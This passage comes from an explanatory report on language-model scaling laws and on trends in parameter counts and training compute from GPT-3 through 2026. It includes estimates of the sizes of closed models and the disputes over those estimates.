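| Ten times the parameters | 1.75 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 0.027 | 0.132 | 1.976 |
| Ten times the data | 175 billion | 3 trillion | 0.059 | 0.057 | 1.933 |

For GPT-3, ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.075, more than twice as much as ten times the parameters. GPT-3 was so large for the amount of text it was trained on that, even with ten times the compute, the best size under the formula is about 173 billion parameters, close to its actual size. The result depends on the starting point. For Chinchilla, which was already close to the best ratio of parameters to data, ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 0.045 and ten times the data by 0.043. Multiplying both parameters and data by about 3.2, which takes the same compute, would lower it by 0.053.

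The formula adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on 404 runs from an earlier project and 134 of their own. They found that increasing parameters and data together helps more than the formula predicts, and that its errors are largest for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter. When they used their smaller runs to predict the loss of their three largest, the formula was off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a version with one extra number for the interaction between size and data. At a loss of 2, a 5% error is 0.1, which is larger than either improvement in the table. The interaction was much weaker in DeepMind's original measurements, so the formula does fit the runs it was based on.

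### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model, so runs that stopped early never reached the low rates that give the best final loss.

Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the earlier result, then changed the method one step at a time. The table shows the exponent after each step on one of their two datasets, and the parameter growth that exponent would imply if training compute grew fivefold a year.

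| Method | Exponent for parameters | Implied growth in parameters per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 3.8-fold |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 3.1-fold |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 2.6-fold |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 2.5-fold |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 2.2-fold |

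The learning-rate schedule made little difference. The last layer, which turns the network's output into next-token probabilities, mattered more because it accounts for a large share of compute in small models. Leaving it out understated their compute by up to about 90%, compared with roughly 10% for larger models.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the optimal training run for some small models. Those models needed extra text to finish the warm-up, which made the optimal number of tokens appear to grow slowly with compute.

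The starting exponent in this table is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88. They then adjusted it because they knew that their batches, the groups of text processed in each training step, were too large for small models.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the adjusted figure and attributed most of the gap to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out. They used the DeepMind formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes in the earlier study, then counted parameters and compute without the embedding. The exponent was 0.74 with the original estimates and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding.

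The two explanations differ on how much parameter counting matters, but both support an exponent near 0.5 and attribute the higher figure to problems that are worst in small models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the DeepMind study's published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from counts based on the models' listed dimensions. The best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts.

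The ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted DeepMind's data with the exponents fixed in advance and got about 36 tokens per parameter. That ratio would make the best model for a given amount of compute about a quarter smaller, but it wouldn't change how fast the best size grows with compute.

### The prediction for parameter growth

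The growth rate follows from the loss formula and C = 6ND. With compute fixed, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens. The best split is the point where shifting a little compute either way no longer lowers the loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly one half, so the best parameter count grows as the square root of compute. The corrected estimates give an exponent of 0.513.

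With training compute growing fivefold a year, parameters should therefore grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which implies parameter growth of 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold. If compute increases 10,000-fold, parameters should increase a hundredfold, compared with more than 800-fold under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73.

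A developer switching to DeepMind's rule would first make its models smaller, then increase their size 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. For GPT-3's training compute, the corrected formula gives about 53 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's actual size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lists this one-time correction among the reasons model sizes fell after GPT-4.

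The square root is an approximation. In one of the two datasets Videau and colleagues analysed, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, which implies that parameter counts grow about 2.5-fold a year. In the other dataset it rose, which implies about 2.1-fold growth. Both trends are less certain at much larger scales, because the researchers fitted them to runs of at most about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a seventieth of GPT-3's training compute.

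### Smaller models trained on more data

The square-root rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not count the cost of using the model afterwards, which rises with the number of active parameters. A company with many users can therefore save money by overtraining, or training a smaller model on more text than the rule would give. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both have a 70-billion-parameter version, though the Llama 3 version took much more compute to train.

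The loss formula suggests that overtraining raises loss by a fairly small amount. The 175-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens is close to the best split. With the same compute, a developer could train a 39-billion-parameter model on 13.4 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many tokens per parameter. The loss would rise from 1.933 to 1.950, about as much as if the developer had halved the compute and kept the best split. The smaller model would need less than a quarter as much compute to generate each token.

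Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the compute available for answering a question, so that a model with a tenth of the parameters got ten times as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. Using 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, they found that the best model was much smaller, and trained on far more text, than DeepMind's rule recommends. They then tested this prediction by training such models, which beat those that followed the rule. The tests covered eight simple tasks.

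Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have moved in this direction. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and in 2025, recent models had about 20 times the ratio DeepMind recommended. The ratio still varies widely between models. In Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data, Qwen2-72B has about 96 tokens per parameter and Nemotron-4 340B has about 26, though both date from June 2024.

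If compute grows fivefold a year and tokens per parameter grow 3.1-fold, active parameters grow by only √(5/3.1), or about 1.3-fold. This estimate is rough because it combines a compute trend for leading models with a data trend for open-weight ones. If developers settled on a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, even a very high one, the slowdown would end and parameters would again grow as the square root of compute.

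### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, compute limits the number of active parameters but not the total. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports experiments that varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the number used per token fixed. Loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank to 0.8%, and the advantage over less sparse designs grew with compute.

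According to *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, hardware limits a model's total size. The chips have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them, which leaves less time for useful calculation. For a cluster of four machines running for five days, the best design was less sparse than the sparsest available, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

Developers may have considerable freedom in choosing a model's total parameter count. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that loss changes little near the best ratio of total to active parameters. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to how many total parameters a model should have. If active parameters grew 2.2-fold in a year and the ratio doubled, total size would grow about 4.5-fold.

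### When new text runs out

Under the square-root rule, the number of training tokens also has to grow 2.2-fold a year. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the loss formula assumes all this text is new. A developer who runs out can train on the same text again, but repeated text helps less each time. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which using text up to about four times worked almost as well as using new text. Further repeats helped noticeably up to about 16 passes and stopped helping at around 40. Four passes would cover less than two years of growth at 2.2-fold a year.

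After that, larger models become the main way to use more compute. If the amount of text stopped growing, fivefold growth in compute could go entirely into fivefold growth in active parameters, but the return would be poor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. Repeating the text too many times raised the loss of a 300-million-parameter model, because the model began to fit peculiarities of that text that don't occur elsewhere. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. A shortage of text could therefore make models grow faster while each increase in size achieves less.

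### From prediction error to task performance

These experiments predict loss, and a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain on tasks. The corrected formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.026 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

A common way to predict accuracy from loss is to fit an S-shaped curve. On this curve, a drop in loss changes accuracy little when a model is mostly guessing, a lot in the middle, and little again when the model already gets most questions right. This works reasonably well for averages over many questions. For single tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse. A neural network trained to predict accuracy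 from earlier results and the losses on individual tokens did 44% better than S-shaped curves across 66 tasks.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on scaling, notes that better ways of scoring tasks remove some, but not all, of this irregularity.

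The same review describes a more encouraging 2025 finding that models trained on the same data had similar capabilities when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size, design and training settings. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different capabilities. Developers often change their data between models, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, so even an accurate forecast of loss isn't enough to predict how much more capable the next model will be.

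## Records of parameter counts from 2018 to 2026

GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, had 117 million parameters in 2018. Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its size, which outsiders usually put at about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's. By that estimate, average growth slowed from about 39-fold a year between GPT-1 and GPT-3 to about 2.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

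The later rate is close to the 2.2-fold a year that the square-root rule predicts, but the rule applies to active parameters, and GPT-4 is probably a mixture-of-experts model. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) lists third-party estimates of 1.76 trillion total and 280 billion active parameters. If those estimates are right, active parameters grew by only about 19% a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Shortly after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end.

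### The reversal of 2023 and 2024

Erdil calculated that the leading models of December 2024 would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters if the growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had continued. But he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Both outperformed GPT-4.

The best evidence for the reversal comes from open-weight models, whose sizes are public. At the end of 2024 the strongest were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. Both also have fewer parameters than GPT-3, and they would still be smaller than GPT-4 even if the estimate of its size were several times too high.

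Erdil estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. To generate a token, chips have to read a model's active weights from memory, so a smaller model answers faster and uses less hardware. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated costs of running models of different sizes on rented Nvidia H200 chips. He concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warned that his figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

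Erdil's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size is closer to a guess. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens, and at that speed and price a very efficient operator might have broken even on a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic made a healthy profit, which would imply a much smaller model.

### Why models shrank

Erdil gave four reasons. One was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule to DeepMind's. Another was the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made overtraining small models worthwhile. A third was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, for instance by training on text the larger one wrote. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from bigger models.

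One of the other two reasons is that a reasoning model may write ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, which makes fast, cheap generation more valuable. The other is that developers were paying to generate synthetic training data. A company can use a lot of compute to produce each training token, for example by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. This raises total spending on compute while the parameter count and the number of training tokens stay the same.

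Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the change in scaling rule could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again. He also thought that very small models would reach a limit even with excellent data, and that better hardware would make larger models affordable.

### Memory limits and checks on outside estimates

Memory also limits how large a model can be. The chips that run a model must hold its weights and a working record of each user's text. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common machine in 2023, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If half of that holds weights and each parameter takes half a byte, the server has room for 640 billion parameters. Nvidia's later GB200 rack links 72 chips with about 14 terabytes of memory, enough for 14 trillion parameters on the same assumptions.

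Developers can exceed these upper limits by spreading a model over several machines and accepting slower answers. GPT-4 would require this at its estimated size, which would fill three of the H100 servers. Storing each parameter in a full byte would halve the number of parameters that fit. A memory limit can make a rumoured size implausible, but a model may be far smaller than the hardware allows.

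Outside estimates can occasionally be compared with a later disclosure. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion. The estimate was about half the disclosed figure, even though the model's total size and number of experts were already public.

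Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 models, reports a better result. He bases his estimates on prices, benchmark scores, chip supplies and private conversations, and considers them accurate to within about a factor of two. He had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 had 3 trillion parameters each, and xAI's chief executive confirmed that number for both in November 2025. However, Thompson chose this example himself, and it counts as only one success because xAI had said publicly that Grok-4 was Grok-3 with more post-training.

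### Estimating size from factual recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from their answers to obscure questions. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a minor museum opened. The method relies on earlier experiments, which suggest that networks store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

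Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Some ask for founding years, and others ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li tested 89 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

A is the score as a fraction of the maximum, and N is the total number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which implies about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the score because the score rises with the logarithm of size. Raising the score by one percentage point raises N by 17%, and raising it by five points more than doubles N.

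The estimate spread quickly online. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran Li's code and found two faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly because several people or places shared a name. The code also raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li wrote that it didn't. Scores could be negative because Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

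That rounding mattered because small models guess more often on questions they can't answer. Raising their negative scores to zero understated the gap between small and large models. A tenfold increase in size then seemed to add few points, so a high score for a closed model appeared to imply a very large number of parameters. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

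Li agreed with the criticism and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li also said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters under ten reasonable combinations of scoring rule and reference models. A revised version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 flawed questions and uses 93 open models.

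| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, original version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–28.7 trillion |
| Critics' correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

A scoring rule's fit to the open models isn't enough to show which estimate is best. Li chose the original rule because it fitted them closely. The critics then found a rule that fitted even better, but they thought its estimates for closed models were too low. Only two of the open models in the revised version have more than about a trillion parameters, so any larger estimate depends on extending the fitted line beyond nearly all the data.

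The revised results also show that a model's estimated size can change greatly without any change in its actual size. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points. On the revised line, ten times the parameters adds 15.9 points, so reasoning increased the model's estimated size twelvefold. Refusals can lower the estimate. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the newer Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

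The method still has some value. When Li left out one open model at a time and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The revised estimate for Grok-3 is 2.1 trillion parameters, with an interval that includes the true 3 trillion.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and recorded how often they produced the correct next word. For 19 dense models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models he gives only a minimum, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size for the 16 he could check. His minimum is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.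 Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, also got a minimum of 111 billion, so GPT-5.4 could be roughly ten times larger than its minimum.

### Disclosed sizes and the newest estimates

The record is firmer for models with published sizes. Moonshot AI's 2025 report *Kimi K2* describes a model with a trillion parameters. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the company's claim that Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) reported that the French company Mistral had announced a model smaller than Kimi K3 in October 2026.

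| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

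From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3, the number of total parameters grew 2.6-fold a year, while the number of active parameters fell by three-quarters overall. Active parameter counts have begun to rise again, at least at Moonshot AI, where they more than tripled between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. None of the three 2026 models in the table has as many active parameters as GPT-3.

The largest closed models are probably bigger. When xAI's chief executive confirmed the size of Grok-3, he also said Grok-5 would have 6 trillion parameters. Li's revised estimate for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion.

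Figures for other recent closed models are little more than rumour. In August 2026, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters and an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the article wrongly attributed to OpenAI. A claim of 10 trillion for Mythos had been circulating since March, when AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) noted that no Anthropic announcement or technical paper supported it.

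### Erdil's forecasts after two years

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok-3 does, if the estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is about right. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* treats Claude Opus 4 as larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus 4 could exceed Sonnet's estimated 400 billion parameters and still be smaller than GPT-4. For GPT-5, the critics' correction of Li's method gives 1.3 trillion, Li's revised version gives 2 trillion and Thompson estimates 3 trillion. The forecast may well have been right, but Grok-3 is the only one of these three models with a disclosed size.

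Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest leading models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. Counting from Grok-3, the forecast would be wrong if a leading model reached 30 trillion parameters by early 2028. Even the rumoured sizes are a third of that. He guessed that models of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would win out over models of 100 trillion, and nearly all the 2026 estimates fall in this range.

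### Average growth since GPT-3

The next table gives average yearly growth in total parameters from GPT-3 to several 2026 figures. The last row shows the parameter count that 2.2-fold yearly growth from GPT-3's actual size would have produced.

| End point | Total parameters | Multiple of GPT-3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, critics' estimate | 1.5 trillion | 8 | 1.4-fold |
| Kimi K3, disclosed | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 1.6-fold |
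| GPT-5.5, Li's revised estimate | 4.7 trillion | 27 | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-6, rumour | 10 trillion | 57 | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.5, Li's original estimate | 9.7 trillion | 55 | 2.0-fold |
| Square-root prediction for April 2026 | 20 trillion | 115 | 2.2-fold |

Every end point is below the predicted 20 trillion parameters, which is inside Li's original interval for GPT-5.5 but above the revised interval and the critics'. Part of the shortfall is because GPT-3 was too large for its compute. If the prediction starts from the recommended 53 billion parameters instead, it gives 6 trillion in April 2026. Reaching that from GPT-3's actual size means growing 1.8-fold a year, which all three intervals allow.

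Disclosed models are far below the prediction, however, when measured by active rather than total parameters. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 31 times as much compute as training GPT-3. For that much compute, the rule would recommend a dense model of about 300 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of GPT-5.5's parameters are active, but the number can be roughly estimated. The three 2026 models in the earlier table have 20 to 33 times as many total parameters as active ones. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion in total and a similar ratio, about 140 billion to 235 billion are active, roughly as many as in GPT-3. If the ratio is instead about six, as estimated for GPT-4, the number would be 750 billion, and active parameters would have grown 1.3-fold a year. That happens to equal the rate calculated earlier from the trend towards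 overtraining.

### Why published growth rates differ

The research firm Omdia reported a much lower growth rate in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (May 2026). It said leading models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at the firm, linked the slowdown to AI agents, which get some of their performance from using software tools rather than from a larger network.

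Much of the gap between Omdia's 5% and the rates in the table comes from the starting point. In a 2022 study of 237 notable systems, Epoch AI found that the largest had already reached about 2 trillion parameters. Growth from there to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion is 7% to 9% a year, not far from Omdia's figure. A series that starts with those early models shows slow growth because they were already so large, though they were not the most capable of their day.

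The growth rate depends heavily on the starting model, even when the series ends with the same one. Up to Kimi K3, total size grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-1, 1.6-fold from GPT-3 and 1.14-fold from GPT-4's estimated size. The fastest recent growth, about fivefold a year, is from the low point of the reversal, GPT-4o's estimated 200 billion parameters, to Li's revised figure for GPT-5.5.

Estimates of growth depend as much on which models a study includes as on the dates it covers. Epoch AI's 2022 data contained very few language models between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters, possibly because developers competing with GPT-3 had to match its size and others stayed well below it. Fitting one trend to all the systems from 2018 to 2022 gave growth of about eightfold a year. Separate fits gave about threefold a year for models below the gap and no measurable growth for those above it. The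 overall trend was steep largely because a group of very large models appeared in 2020.

GPT-3 is a better starting point for comparing size with capability than the largest network of 2021, because it was among the most capable models when it came out. The models at the end of the comparison should also be leading ones. Even so, an average over six years describes no particular period well, because sizes rose, fell by perhaps a factor of nine and then rose again.

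### Smaller models that outperform larger ones

Parameter count alone did not predict capability during the reversal, when newer models were both smaller and better. Newer, smaller models have also outperformed larger ones in cases where both sizes are public. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach summarises examples collected by the researcher Sara Hooker. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. In both pairs, the larger model has about 22 times as many parameters.

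*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters that roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model more than six times its size, on a test of Korean office work. Its developers had trained it specifically for such work, and it scored 86.8 on the test, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. Training for a particular job can make up for a large difference in size on that job without making the smaller model equal to the larger one in general.

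Between 2020 and 2024 developers also improved their data and methods, and those improvements outweighed the loss of parameters. The smaller counts therefore don't show that adding parameters has no effect.

Size remains a good predictor of factual recall. In Li's data, total parameter count explains 91% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, but only 52% of the variation on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning. Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two percentage points a month, while factual recall showed no clear improvement between September 2023 and June 2026. Critics of the original paper found the same lack of improvement in recall when they reanalysed its data. Developers now get much better reasoning from a given number of parameters, but storing more facts still takes a larger model.

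## Records of training compute since 2020

The training compute of leading models has grown much faster than their parameter counts. Epoch AI reports that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months.

The trend covers language models that were among the five largest by training compute at release. Performance is not a criterion, so a large model that performed poorly is included even if a better but smaller one is left out.

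### How the choice of models affects the rate

In 2024 Epoch AI measured growth for several groups of models. Its "notable" models are those that set a record, were widely cited, had many users or mattered historically.

| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest AI models at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
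| Ten largest AI models at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at any time | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |

The 9.5-fold rate comes from language models catching up with the largest AI systems, which at first used far more training compute. The gap closed around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, and from then on the compute used to train the largest language models grew at roughly the same pace as in the rest of the field.

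A series that begins with GPT-1 mixes the two periods. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. By those figures, training compute grew about 8.6-fold a year, a rate no group of leading models has sustained since 2020.

### Estimates for models whose makers disclose little

When a developer publishes neither parameter and token counts nor details of its chips, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

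Where even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason.

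Many models therefore have no compute estimate. Our World in Data found that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database in December 2026 lacked one, including many of the newest leading models.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A training run uses more compute if it has more chips, has faster chips or runs for longer. Epoch AI used models that were among the ten largest at release to estimate how fast each factor grew.

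| Source of growth | Growth per year since 2018 | 10th–90th percentile | More recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | about 2.5-fold (inferred) |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 1.4-fold since 2020 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | no separate estimate |

The three rates since 2018 multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth measured directly, because the data are missing different details for different models. The more recent rate for run length comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 38 language models. If total compute grows fivefold a year, while runs lengthen 1.4-fold and chips still speed up 1.41-fold, the number of chips has to grow about 2.5-fold. This 2.5-fold figure also includes any improvement in how fully developers use their chips, which Epoch AI estimated at around 1.1-fold a year from only 22 models.

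Spending offers a rough check on the growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better value per dollar.

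### The largest runs against the trend line

The next table projects training compute from GPT-3 to the release dates of later models, assuming fourfold and fivefold growth. All five had the highest recorded training compute, or close to it, when they were released.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Fourfold line | Fivefold line | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
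| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.5-fold |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2-fold |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.7-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.2-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.6-fold |

Every model up to Grok 4 lies between the two lines. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, falls below both, at about half the fourfold line and an eighth of the fivefold line. Since Grok 4, the largest known training run has grown only 1.9-fold in 14 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

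GPT-6 Astra also falls short of fivefold annual growth measured from later models than GPT-3. That rate would have reached 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026 starting from GPT-4, or 3.4 × 10²⁷ starting from Grok 4. An error in Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute could account for some of the gap. If the model used three times as much compute as estimated, it would fall between the lines drawn from GPT-3, though still well below the upper one.

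Epoch AI's trend is still fivefold growth a year because it is an average since 2020, and most of the data come from before the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. A company may also have completed a larger training run without releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate its compute. The record to September 2026 supports growth of four- to fivefold a year up to mid-2025 and suggests slower growth since.

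*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov quotes Anthropic's description of these models as "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He adds that the statement does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

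The most capable models are thus not necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That implies that compute grew less than 1.6-fold a year among the best-performing models, while it grew fivefold a year in the largest runs. Comparing the capability of the best-performing models with the compute of the largest runs would overstate how much extra compute went into the gains.

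### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

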